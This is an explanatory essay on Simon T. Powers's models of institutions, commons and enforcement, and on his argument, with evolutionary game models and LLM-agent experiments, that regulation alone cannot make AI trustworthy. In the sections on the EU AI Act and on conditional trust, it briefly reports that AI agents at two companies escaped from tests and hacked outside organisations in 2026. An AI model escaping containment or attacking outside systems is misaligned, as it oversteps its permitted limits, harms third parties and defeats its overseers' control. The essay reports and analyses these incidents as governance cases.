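# Simon T. Powers on institutions and why regulation alone cannot make AI trustworthy

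## Simon T. Powers and his theory of institutions

Simon T. Powers is a computer scientist at the University of Stirling who models how people come to cooperate and how they make the rules they live under. In AI governance he is best known for the claim that regulation alone will not produce justifiable trust in AI, which he and a large group of co-authors made in *The stuff we swim in* (Powers, Linnyk and colleagues, 2023). Before turning to AI governance, he worked for more than a decade mainly on irrigation ditches, village commons and Neolithic chiefs, and much of his thinking about AI regulators starts from that work.

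According to his Edinburgh Napier University profile, Powers completed a PhD at Southampton in 2010 on why cooperative groups form, then worked with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson at Bath in 2011. From 2011 to 2015 he was in Laurent Lehmann's group at the University of Lausanne, in a department of ecology and evolution. The core of his theory dates from those years. At Edinburgh Napier he applied it to artificial agents that share a resource, as in smart grids and cloud computing. By August 2024 he had moved to Stirling, where he is now Lecturer in Trustworthy Computer Systems, according to the university's record of *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*, a conference paper he co-wrote (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026).

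### Who pays to punish

Suppose twenty farmers could dig a channel that would water everyone's fields. A farmer who digs bears the full burden of that work but gets only a twentieth of the benefit it adds. Each farmer does better by leaving the work to the others, but if they all do this, the channel never gets dug. Economists call the channel a public good, and a farmer who takes the water without digging a free-rider.

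Punishing free-riders could make them contribute, but the punisher loses time and makes enemies. When one farmer frightens a neighbour into digging, all twenty gain, including those who stayed out of the quarrel. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and people can free-ride on it, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. Many biologists had tried to solve it by explaining why people would punish others even when they lose by it themselves, for instance because groups with such people win wars.

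Powers and Lehmann (2013), in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, doubted that people often do this outside the laboratory. Field studies of well-run commons had found that enforcers were paid. Three Japanese villages hired monitors to patrol their common land and let them demand money and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. In the *huerta* irrigation systems of Spain, farmers who served as monitors could keep a third of the fine. A monitor who slacked could quickly lose the job.

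The central idea of Powers's theory is that people first bargain over rules and then act under them. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, describe this as two linked games, following the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In the political game, members of a group set the rules. Villagers who share water, for example, argue about how much each may take, who repairs the banks and what fine a cheat must pay. In the economic game, they farm, trade and perhaps cheat under those rules. They may play the economic game every day and the political game only once in several generations. An institution is a set of rules together with a way of making and enforcing them, and it works by changing what people gain or lose by their actions. How people fare under a set of rules affects whether those rules spread,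 so rules and behaviour evolve together.

Game theorists already knew that selfish players can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly, because each can punish a cheat later. This result, called the folk theorem, holds only under certain conditions, and much of the 2016 paper is an argument that institutions create them. One condition is that players care about the future. Between 1200 and 1800, most of the villages in one study of the Italian Alps let a family buy or sell rights in the common land only if a majority of the other villagers agreed, which tied families and their descendants to the place. Players also have to know how others behaved. Under the medieval Law Merchant, a trader could pay a judge to look up whether a prospective partner had disputes on record. The judge could fine cheats but not force them to pay. They had reason to pay anyway, because a trader with an unpaid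 fine lost future business.

Repeated games, however, have endless possible equilibria, many of them hardly better than no cooperation, and people who act separately may never find a good one. If they can talk, they can choose one together. Powers and colleagues call this a change of "social contract", a phrase they take from the game theorist Ken Binmore. The contract is the equilibrium itself, a pattern of conduct that each person has reason to follow while the others do, without a signed agreement or a sovereign to enforce it.

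### Groups that write their own rules

Powers and Lehmann built a simulation in 2013 to test whether such an institution could arise where there was none. It has fifty patches of land, each able at first to support about twenty people. Everyone has two cultural traits, which children take from their parents with occasional random changes. The first trait is a type. Asocials fend for themselves, cooperators join the group and contribute, and defectors join but contribute nothing. Everyone is asocial at the start. The second trait is an opinion, *h*, about the share of the group's product that should go into technology such as irrigation, with the rest, 1 − *h*, going into catching and punishing defectors.

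A generation then runs as follows.

1. The joiners on each patch settle the rule by averaging their opinions. Each pays 0.1 for the time this takes, out of a basic growth rate of 2.
2. Each cooperator pays a further 0.1 and produces 0.9 units of the public good.
3. The group divides the product as the rule directs. The punishment fund falls in equal parts on the defectors, while the technology raises the number of joiners the patch can feed, up to a ceiling.
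4. People have children, more of them if their costs are low and the patch is uncrowded. Some children move to another patch and take their opinions along.

The rule deters free-riding only if defectors lose more than they save. In a patch with 18 cooperators, 2 defectors and *h* at 0.85, the cooperators produce 16.2 units. Of that, 15% is 2.43, so each defector loses about 1.2 to save 0.1. If *h* rises to 0.99, each defector loses only 0.08 and gains by free-riding again. The loss also depends on the ratio of cooperators to defectors. With 2 cooperators and 18 defectors, each defector loses less than 0.02 even with *h* at 0.85.

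In the simulations, cooperators spread from a few mutants to nearly the whole population, and *h* settled between 0.8 and 0.9. Groups that spent most of their product on technology, and just enough on enforcement, grew from 20 people to about 200. When Powers and Lehmann raised the limit on what technology could add, groups reached 1,000 people and cooperation still persisted.

In Powers and Lehmann's model, good rules spread through migration between groups whose rules differ. A patch with a good rule feeds more people and sends out more migrants, who then move their new group's rule towards their old group's. No group has to conquer another. When Powers and Lehmann put everyone in a single mixed group, the institution failed. In that case, a person's opinion about the rule affects all joiners alike, so no opinion benefits its holder more than any other and *h* drifts at random. Once it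 drifts too close to 1, defectors replace cooperators and the technology decays. Asocials, who spend no resources on negotiation, then replace the defectors.

Groups also have to start small for cooperation to take off reliably. They had to start even smaller when negotiation was more burdensome or there was more migration between patches. The result also held when the group adopted the most common opinion or a single leader's opinion instead of the average. Powers and Lehmann claim only that the explanation is logically coherent. They point out that early irrigation farmers may have lived up to 250 times more densely than hunter-gatherers, which makes growth on this scale plausible, though it does not show that institutions caused it.

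### When members keep up their own rules

The simulation leaves the second-order problem partly unsolved because its punishment fund finds and punishes defectors automatically. In *Modelling enduring institutions*, Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018) examined when self-interested members will do the work of enforcement themselves.

They began from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who had studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users run themselves, some of them for a thousand years. Ostrom drew out eight principles of the ones that last:

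1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules on taking and contributing fit local conditions.
3. The users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. There is a cheap and easy way to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
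8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, nested in layers.

Helping to set the rules does not by itself make people obey them, as Ostrom also found. In simulations by the computer scientist Jeremy Pitt and colleagues, the first three principles were enough only when every agent complied. Once agents could cheat, the institution also needed monitoring, penalties and a way to settle disputes.

The principles describe institutions that last, but not what gives anyone an incentive to monitor, so Powers and colleagues wrote down the payoffs. A member who contributes loses *C* and adds *a* units to the common pool. A monitor checks *p* other members and loses *d* for each check, and a free-rider who is caught loses *s*. A member does better by contributing when the expected penalty for free-riding exceeds *C*, which happens when monitors make up more than *C*/(*ps*) of the group. If *C* is 1,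 a monitor checks 4 people and the penalty is 5, more than one member in twenty has to monitor.

What would induce that one in twenty to do it depends on how the group raises the money. Suppose first that each member decides alone whether to pay into a monitoring fund. The benefit of a payment spreads over everyone and the payer gets nothing extra, so self-interested members do not pay. There is no monitoring and then no cooperation, whatever values the costs and penalties take. Now suppose the group decides together to set aside a fraction *b* of the common pool for monitors. Full cooperation can then sustain itself, provided that

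*b* > *dC*/(*as*).

If checking one person costs 0.5 and each contribution adds 2 units, the group must set aside just over 5% of its pool. The same selfish people who fail in the first case succeed in the second, and the only change is that they decided on the payment together, in the political game. Powers later applied the same question to AI regulators.

Starting an institution is still a problem, because where nobody contributes, the pool is empty and cannot pay monitors, and without monitors nobody contributes. Some members, the same one in twenty here, must first monitor without pay. The authors suggest that a new group should set *b* high and lower it later, and that an established group may have enough left over to repay its founders. They also admit that people who look only at their present payoff would never volunteer, so the model better explains how an institution keeps going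 than how it starts.

### How a strategy spreads

These results come from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when people copy those who do better. Biologists developed it for animals, where strategies spread because successful animals leave more offspring. Among people, strategies can spread without genetic inheritance or much reasoning, since a farmer can copy a prosperous neighbour without working out why the neighbour prospers. Powers's work on AI repeatedly uses two tools from this theory, and *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, explains both.

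The imitation rule is for populations of limited size. Person A, with payoff *f*<sub>A</sub>, looks at a randomly chosen person B, with payoff *f*<sub>B</sub>, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>).

The number β, called the strength of selection, sets how much payoffs affect copying. When β is 0, A copies B half the time, whatever their payoffs. When β is 1, A has an 88% chance of copying someone who earns 2 more and a 12% chance of copying someone who earns 2 less. People therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy. The modellers usually also add a small chance that someone switches strategy at random, because otherwise a strategy that had died out could never return.

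For very large populations these accidents average out and an equation takes over. If a share *x* of the population uses one of two strategies, the replicator equation gives the rate at which *x* changes:

*x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff of that strategy − payoff of the other).

In the earlier example, contributing costs 1, a monitor checks 4 people and the penalty is 5. If 7.5% of members monitor, a free-rider can expect to lose 1.5, so contributing has an advantage of 0.5. When a tenth of the group contributes, that share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. The rate rises to 0.125 when half contribute, then falls back to 0.045 at nine tenths because few people remain to convert. If only 2.5% monitor, the advantage becomes −0.5 and contributing declines at the same rates. If nobody contributes (*x* = 0), the share stays at zero however advantageous contributing would be, because there is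 nobody to copy.

### Rules that serve a few

The bargaining described so far has looked fairly equal, with every joiner's opinion counting the same, but Powers has spent about as much effort on why that equality tends not to last. One reason is the time it takes a group to decide. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020) argued in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy* that hierarchy can evolve because it speeds up group decisions. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, clans of a few hundred people settle their dealings with other groups in meetings where all the men must agree, which would be impossible in a country of millions.

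In *Playing the political game*, Powers, Perret and Currie (2023) added this to the 2013 model. Instead of taking a simple average, people talk until their opinions are close enough, and the time they spend talking reduces their growth rate. Each person also has a degree of influence, which can evolve. Agreement takes longer in bigger groups, and longest where everyone has equal influence. Over a wide range of conditions, groups therefore shifted from equality to hierarchy as they grew. The drawback is that the agreed rule ends up closer to what the more influential members wanted.

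In *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, Powers and Lehmann (2014) asked how despots could arise among equals whom nobody could yet coerce. In their model, people's preference for hierarchy, leaders' despotism and followers' readiness to leave evolve together. Powers explained to Live Science, in *Origins of Hierarchy*, that people follow leaders voluntarily at first, when the leaders give them enough in return. Leadership turns despotic when surplus food makes the led groups grow until leaderless groups can no longer survive in the same area, and moving away becomes difficult. Early intensive farming probably met both conditions for the first time.

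A leader in that position can dominate politics and decide, for example, how much of the irrigation surplus to keep. Powers and colleagues had called the outcome an extractive institution, a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for rules that reward only a few. In a rival account, elites built the first states by force and conquest, with little need for consent. The 2016 paper accepts that the two processes may both have been at work, but argues that coercive hierarchies take a lot of resources to maintain and are prone to collapse. Simulations cannot show which path a particular society took, but they do identify what restrains a leader. In the 2014 model, it is the followers' ability to leave, which a farmer who depends on one irrigation system has largely lost.

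## The 2023 argument that trust depends on more than rules

In his work on commons, Powers had studied how people make rules and keep them. *The stuff we swim in*, published in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in December 2023, is about how much rules can do when everything around them is changing. The title alludes to a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, which opens with fish that do not know what water is. Powers and colleagues used "the stuff" to mean the surroundings, such as culture and technology, that affect people's decisions without their noticing.

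The twelve authors argued that two views they considered common leave out the circumstances in which a person decides whether to trust a system. One view is that regulators can make AI trustworthy by letting companies release only systems that can explain their outputs. The other is that nobody can control AI and it will bring down human society.

### Trust carried over from people

Their argument starts with chatbots. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri had already accustomed people to talking to machines, but made their limits plain, for example by announcing that they were resorting to a web search. A chatbot answers questions on almost any topic, and will answer like a lawyer or a coach if the user asks. People therefore treat it as a social actor, like a teacher or a friend, and may rely on it for things it does badly. In one study they cite, 78% of respondents were willing to use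 ChatGPT to diagnose themselves, though that figure doesn't measure harm. Whether such trust goes too far depends on how good the answers are, and they have improved a great deal since 2023.

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) explain how this trust could arise. People take fluent language, apparent empathy, quick and confident replies, and convenience as signs of competence, whether or not the system is reliable. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson who works for the company that runs it. Their short position paper draws on earlier psychology and has no experiment of its own. It implies that the EU's principles for trustworthy AI could reduce people's trust in chatbots, because they call for openness about a system's limits and its use of data. A rule might therefore make a system more deserving of trust while people trust it less.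 Such a rule would still succeed by the standard of the 2023 paper, whose title refers to "justifiable" trust.

### From triangle to pentagon

Powers and colleagues describe the usual picture of AI governance as a triangle of regulators, creator and AI system. Regulators write rules for creators and certify their systems, and users trust a system because they trust its creator and the regulators. Two of the co-authors, Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, had earlier called this "proxy trust", which people rely on when they step into a lift without looking at the cable.

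Powers and colleagues call the triangle a fairy tale because it leaves out the fact that regulators and creators have aims of their own, which need not benefit the user. In their second model, the square, four kinds of actor surround the person:

- governments and regulators
- powerful organisations, including the companies that create AI
- academia
- the commentariat, meaning journalists and others who comment on AI in public

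Five "fields" lie behind all of them: culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology. Culture, for example, includes norms such as respecting the word of one's elders, which influence what people do regardless of what they privately think. The paper covers nature in much less detail.

The word "field" comes from physics, where a gravitational field affects every particle in it. Tracking how each particle pulls on every other is usually impractical, so physicists often replace those pulls with one average background, called a mean field, and hold it constant while the particles move. Modellers of society make a similar simplification. In a typical model of reputation, everyone judges others by the same norm, which stays fixed while people decide how to behave.

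The shortcut works only if the background changes much more slowly than the people in it. Suppose a university sets its rules on essays once a decade. A model of how students write can treat the available software as fixed if the software also changes only once a decade, but not if a much better chatbot arrives every term. Modellers could update the software and the students separately, but the students in the model might then be reacting to last term's software.

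To keep the two in step, the authors propose the Boltzmann–Vlasov equations. Boltzmann's part describes what happens when particles meet, and Vlasov's part describes how they move in a field. To make the equations manageable, the authors split the technology field φ into a steady average and a fluctuation:

φ = φ̄ + η.

The average φ̄ stays in the background, while the fluctuation η enters the model as extra agents that interact with people as other agents do. Technology therefore appears as both a field and an actor, and the square becomes a pentagon with the AI system as its fifth corner. The paper also depicts the technology field growing over time and squeezing the other four. Its examples are universities, where chatbots had driven a year of debate about teaching and assessment, and the $100 million cost of training GPT-4, which only a few companies could afford.

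The physics supports less of this than its prominence in the article suggests. The article neither solves the equations nor fits them to data, and it gives no way to measure the strength of a field such as culture. It derives no prediction from the model, though it says the model offers "predictive leverage". The claim that technology will squeeze out culture or knowledge rests on the examples. It does not follow from splitting φ in two, which is a way to handle a background that changes fast.

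The split also doesn't explain why people treat chatbots as social actors, though the authors say it does. Batteries could improve as quickly as chatbots without people treating them as social actors, and a chatbot that never changed again would still seem like someone to talk to. Gulati and Oliver's explanation, that people respond to a chatbot's conversation, fits both cases.

Making AI an actor also fits poorly with what three of the co-authors had written two years earlier. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complained that companies use the label "AI" to make a product seem separate from the people behind it, who can then avoid blame. Their example was the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, which was blamed for doing what people had designed it to do. The 2023 article ends with a similar argument, that people and organisations are what must be safe, rather than "AI". It can still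 be useful to model a chatbot as an agent, but the pentagon makes it easier to forget the people who built the AI.

### Law lag and the AI Act

The article gives practical reasons against relying on regulation alone. Technology has often moved on by the time governments draft, pass and enforce a law, a delay the authors call "law lag". Courts may need further years to settle what the law means. Regulators are also slowed by having to weigh conflicting interests, and their rules may go too far and block useful products. Large companies can best afford to stay ahead. Some creators also make misleading claims about their ethics, which the authors call "bluewashing".

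Powers and colleagues use the CumEx scandal as their historical example. Traders and banks claimed refunds of dividend tax that they had never paid, and the authorities discovered the loopholes only when people were already exploiting them. Powers and colleagues accept that regulation works where conditions are stable enough. Brake checks, for example, change little from year to year, and the paper cites a link, found in many countries, between compulsory vehicle inspections and the number of road accidents.

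They based their account of the EU's AI Act on the 2021 proposal, which sorted systems into four levels of risk. It banned the riskiest and required certification for high-risk ones, such as most medical applications. The final law also covers the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Creators of the most advanced of these models must assess and reduce the risks themselves, but they need no certificate before release, so users have no official certificate in which to place their proxy trust.

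They do have a powerful regulator, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from these creators, test their models and order them to reduce risks. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if talking fails.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within ten weeks. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and demanded more. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies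 in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January.

This weakens the law-lag argument in one respect. The EU now has rules for the technology that prompted the article, and it began using them on a new kind of incident within months. But the Commission gained these powers five years after it proposed the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out that the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in in July 2026, the last month before the Commission could enforce them.

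The Act may also have a loophole. It exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers the two incidents because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. As with CumEx, the possible loophole drew wide attention only after something had gone wrong, though neither news report suggests that the companies meant to exploit it.

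Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the part of the Act that most resembles the triangle, the duties for high-risk systems. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the Commission gained its new powers. Some of these duties will now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the preamble, published by the Council of the European Union, legislators mention delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The legislators had finished their part, but the people writing the standards fell behind. On this evidence, law lag is real but can be overcome, since the EU did catch up with the largest creators, though several years late.

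### Educated citizens or visible regulators

Powers and colleagues put most weight on education as a remedy. They compare it to road safety. When cars became common, even people who never learned to drive had to learn how to behave near traffic. Citizens would likewise learn how to use AI, what ethical questions it raises and who gains from it, without having to study algorithms. Lessons would start early and also cover the benefits of AI, so that its effects do not look inevitably bad. People who understand the forces acting on them could then form coalitions and change those forces. They admit that such education might mostly reach people who are already well off and well educated, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else.

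They also want academia and the commentariat to regain influence, since industry has taken over much of the basic research that universities used to do. They want AI to support public consultations, citizens' assemblies and cooperatives that manage members' data. These proposals are based on what they call civic dignity, which people have when others treat them as full participants in democratic decisions. People lose it when someone tricks them into a choice, or when officials use AI in policing or sentencing without telling them or getting their consent. Powers and his co-authors ask at what point citizens should demand the right to a human decision.

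This argument depends on citizens being able to judge AI at least roughly, though not on the Boltzmann–Vlasov equations. Knowles and Richards (2021) had already argued in *The Sanction of Authority* that citizens cannot do this. Most people, they wrote, never choose to adopt AI. Other people's systems make decisions about them, often without their knowledge, and nobody could check so many systems one by one. The public can therefore trust AI only as a whole, if it sees that there are rules and that those who break them face consequences. Knowles and Richards call this trust in "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that organisations follow and the resources for enforcing them, which is close to Powers's own definition of an institution. They attribute public distrust to weak regulation and argue that it has little to do with people's failure to understand how AI works.

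Some survey evidence supports their view. In the Carnegie Council's *three practical things that AI regulators need to do* (2022), Hilary Sutcliffe quotes a British government study of attitudes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trust in the rules governing technology was the strongest predictor of whether people saw a role for digital technology in the response, ahead of age, education and belief that the technology would work. This finding is a correlation and predates the current chatbots. The study also measured general schooling, while Powers and colleagues mean education about AI. Still, the finding makes it harder to treat regulation as a minor source of trust.

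Trust in institutions does not always carry over to AI, however. *Conditional Values* (2026) points to research on content moderation in which, under some conditions, people who distrusted other humans trusted AI more. Good regulators therefore cannot count on making the public trust AI, but they can help make AI deserve trust. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, makes the same distinction, noting that people can mistakenly trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. Maggetti argues that in critical settings trust is justified only if an independent regulator checks the system, and that people should stay watchful even then. But Maggetti leaves open whether regulators can keep up with AI. The argument rests on thought experiments about a Soviet missile warning centre and the Chernobyl reactor, so it cannot show how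 the public would respond to such checks. Gulati (2026), in *Earned, Not Manufactured*, also considers rules necessary but wants them to draw on evidence about what leads people to trust the systems that deserve it.

The claim that regulation *alone* will not be enough holds up well, partly because it is modest. Knowles and Richards come closest to denying it, but the regulation they have in mind includes outside audits and officials who visibly enforce the rules, which is much more than passing a law. The remedies are the weaker half of the article, because each citizen can leave the work of organising a coalition to others, which is the free-rider problem Powers had studied in commons. Powers and his co-authors insist that companies and regulators do not stand above vested interests, but hope that academics and journalists will, and they don't say who would pay for that independence. They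 also leave unclear what would lead a regulator, which has its own aims, to make the effort to enforce the rules.

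## Why regulators need a reason to enforce, and users who judge them

Powers and ten co-authors examined the regulator's motives in *Trust AI Regulation?*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and in the journal *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in July 2025. The corresponding author, The Anh Han of Teesside University, has worked with Powers on most of his models of AI governance.

Alalawi and colleagues' game has three populations: users, creators and regulators. In each encounter, one member of each population makes one choice. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or stays away from it. The creator either complies by building safely at extra cost or defects and avoids that cost. The regulator either enforces the rules or saves the effort. Choices then spread by imitation within each population, following the replicator equation when the populations are very large. The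 variables *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of users who trust, creators who comply and regulators who enforce.

A population of regulators can include private audit firms as well as the few regulators that most countries have. Alalawi and colleagues point out that governments may delegate enforcement to such firms, which have their own profits to look after.

The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

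- A user who adopts a safe system gains 4. An unsafe system gives only a fraction ε of that, called the risk factor, which is negative if the system does net harm. At ε = 0.2 the user still gains 0.8, and at ε = −0.1 the user loses 0.4.
- A creator gains 4 when a user adopts its system. Building safely costs it *c*<sub>P</sub> = 0.5. If it defects and an enforcing regulator catches it, it pays a fine of *u* = 1.5.
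- A regulator receives funding of *b*<sub>R</sub> = 4 when a user adopts the system, for instance from a tax on AI sales. Enforcing costs it *c*<sub>R</sub> = 0.5, and punishing a creator costs it a further *v* = 0.5.

In the baseline version, enforcing changes a regulator's average payoff by

−*c*<sub>R</sub> − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*.

This is negative whatever the users and creators do. For example, if all users trust and half the creators defect, a regulator loses 0.75 by enforcing. The funding does not appear in the formula because the regulator receives it whether or not it enforces. The fine does not appear either, so a government could raise it a hundredfold without giving any regulator a reason to impose it.

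Enforcement therefore dies out, and then compliance does too. Complying changes a creator's payoff by *uxz* − *c*<sub>P</sub>, which is −0.5 once nobody enforces. Creators don't lose sales by selling unsafe systems either, because users choose without knowing whether a system is safe. If ε is above zero, everyone ends up using unsafe AI, and if it is below zero, nobody uses AI.

### Paying regulators for each catch

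One remedy is a government reward, *b*<sub>fo</sub>, each time a regulator catches an unsafe creator whose system someone has adopted. Enforcing then changes the regulator's payoff by

*x*(1 − *y*)(*b*<sub>fo</sub> − *v*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>.

Suppose all users trust and the reward is 2, which leaves 1.5 after the cost of punishing. Regulators do better by enforcing only while more than a third of creators defect, because a one-in-three chance of earning 1.5 just covers the 0.5 cost of enforcing. By the same calculation with the fine, creators do better by complying only while more than a third of regulators enforce.

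Compliance and enforcement therefore rise and fall in a cycle. When most creators comply, regulators who enforce find too few offenders to cover their costs, so other regulators stop copying them. Once fewer than a third of regulators enforce, creators do better by defecting. When more than a third of creators defect, regulators do better by enforcing again, and the cycle restarts.

Over a full cycle, two-thirds of creators comply and one-third of regulators enforce, on average. If the government doubles the fine to 3, average compliance stays at two-thirds and average enforcement halves to one-sixth, because fewer regulators are now enough to deter creators. How much of the AI is safe depends instead on the reward. If the government raises it until 5 is left after the cost of punishing, average compliance rises to 90%.

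A regulator whose income depends on catching violators needs people to keep breaking the rules. The Spanish irrigation monitors who kept a third of each fine had the same incentive. In Powers's 2018 model of commons, by contrast, the group went on paying its monitors from the common pool even when nobody cheated.

Alalawi and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 users, 100 creators and 100 regulators, where chance matters more. If unsafe AI still left its users slightly better off, a high enough reward for catching unsafe creators produced a mixture of safe and unsafe development. If unsafe AI did net harm, users stopped using AI, and regulators could no longer earn the reward.

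The preprint has a few small errors that don't affect its main conclusions. It calls the cycle a stable limit cycle, which would draw in populations from other starting points. With all users trusting, the equations instead give closed loops whose width depends on where the populations start. For AI that does net harm when unsafe, the preprint also lists as stable a state in which all users trust and all creators comply without any enforcement. This state is unstable because a creator who defects there raises its payoff by 0.5 with no risk of punishment. The formula for a state in which all three populations are split also leaves out the cost of enforcing. With that corrected and ε at −0.1, 37% of users trust, 9% of creators comply and 91% of regulators enforce, but any small disturbance moves the populations away from this state.

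### Users who look at the regulator first

The other remedy gives users a new strategy, conditional trust. A user who follows it adopts an AI system only if the regulator has a good reputation, which in the model is public and always accurate. A regulator that does not enforce now loses its users, and its funding goes with them. Enforcing changes its payoff by

*b*<sub>R</sub>*x* + (*b*<sub>fo</sub> − *v*)*x*(1 − *y*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>,

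where *x* is now the share of users who trust conditionally. The table gives the result for each version of the game when every user trusts, conditionally in the last two rows.

| What a regulator gains by enforcing | All creators comply | All creators defect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.5 | −1 |
| Reward of 2 per catch | −0.5 | +1 |
| Conditional trust, no reward | +3.5 | +3 |
| Conditional trust, no reward, enforcing costs 5 | −1 | −1.5 |

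In the third row, regulators do better by enforcing even when there is nobody to catch, which stops the cycle. A regulator that slackens loses 3.5, a creator that defects saves 0.5 but loses 1.5, and a user who stays away gives up 4. Nobody gains by changing, so trust, safety and enforcement sustain one another. In the simulations with 100 members per population, this outcome occurred at every level of reward, whether or not unsafe AI did net harm.

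The result fails when enforcing is expensive. At a cost of 5, the regulator spends more than the 4 it receives, so it does better by giving up both the work and the funding. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible because testing the most advanced models takes computing power and experts, and regulators must compete with AI companies for both. A reward above 1.5 per catch makes enforcing worthwhile again when all creators defect, but it also brings back the cycle.

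When enforcement is expensive, conditional trust can leave users worse off than blind trust. At ε = 0.2, a user who refuses an unsafe system gives up a gain of 0.8. But ε measures only effects on the user. The AI agents that hacked outside organisations in 2026 harmed people who had not chosen to use them, and the model leaves such people out.

Without a reward, regulators do better by enforcing only when more than one in seven users trusts conditionally. Below that share, a population with no enforcement, compliance or adoption stays that way. Users who trust conditionally adopt nothing in that state, so they get the same payoff as people who avoid AI altogether. In a finite population, their share can therefore drift past one in seven by chance.

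Users in this version either judge the regulator or stay away. If users who trust blindly are added, not everyone has to judge. When all creators comply and all users trust, either blindly or conditionally, a regulator gains by enforcing as long as more than one user in eight trusts conditionally, since an eighth of the funding of 4 covers the enforcement cost of 0.5. But the users who judge the regulator protect everyone else and earn no more than the blind trusters. If judging takes any effort, each of them would do better to leave it to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

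### Language models in the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, again including Powers, had language models play the same game. Three AI agents played the regulator, the developer and the user, and a written prompt explained the payoffs. All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and on Mistral AI's Mistral Large in others.

The software, called FAIRGAME, takes a prompt template and a file with the payoffs and settings. In each round it fills in the template, adds the history of earlier rounds, prompts each agent for a choice and calculates the payoffs. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *FAIRGAME*, where they had four models play two classic games in five languages. The outcomes varied with the model and the language, and some were far from what game theory predicts.

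The agents in the replay do not copy more successful ones, so nothing evolves. In the one-shot game, where each agent makes a single decision, GPT-4o's users mostly stayed away when they could not see the regulator's reputation, although its regulators often enforced. When users could see it, GPT-4o's agents trusted and complied more, even where enforcing cost 5 and the theory predicts failure. Mistral Large's agents tended to trust, comply and enforce without reputations, even at the high cost, but with reputations they settled on no trust, no safety and no enforcement at either cost.

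Buscemi and colleagues also ran ten-round games, in which agents could respond to each other's earlier moves. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped at first and then recovered. Those games did not include conditional trust. Summarizing all the repeated games, they write that users showed mixed or fairly high trust when there were no reputations and did not trust when there were. This conflicts with the discerning-user result, though their detailed account of Mistral Large is less clear-cut.

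In a last test, the researchers gave the models personalities, such as a risk-averse user, an aggressive developer or a strict regulator. They used one-shot games with conditional trust and enforcement that only slightly reduced the regulator's payoff, where the theory predicts full cooperation. Most games with either model still ended without trust, safety or enforcement. This is partly unsurprising, since the researchers prompted the risk-averse user to reject new AI systems. But GPT-4o had cooperated in the same setting without personalities, so a short description was enough to reverse its behaviour.

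Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models may have picked up distrust of regulators from their training data. Both models are now old, and later studies have used other games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended FAIRGAME to a public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma with varying stakes. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reviews research that also found large differences between models. In games that Willis and colleagues ran in 2025, for example, the choice of model affected how well aggressive strategies did against cooperative ones. Rerunning the regulation game on current models might or might not produce the same results.

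Such experiments are useful for learning how a particular model would behave if a company or government gave it a role in regulation, but they are poor evidence about people. GPT-4o and Mistral Large faced the same payoffs and reacted to reputations in opposite ways, and the experiment doesn't show which of them, if either, resembles the public. Having people play the three roles for money would be a better test.

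### Whether people can judge a regulator

The discerning-user result depends on users knowing whether a regulator does its job, and surveys suggest that few do. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that the survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In China, 49% knew of some rule, but in the Czech Republic only 5% did, although the EU's AI Act was already in force there. The worldwide figure of 17% is above the one in eight that the game requires, but people who know that a law exists may not know whether anyone enforces it.

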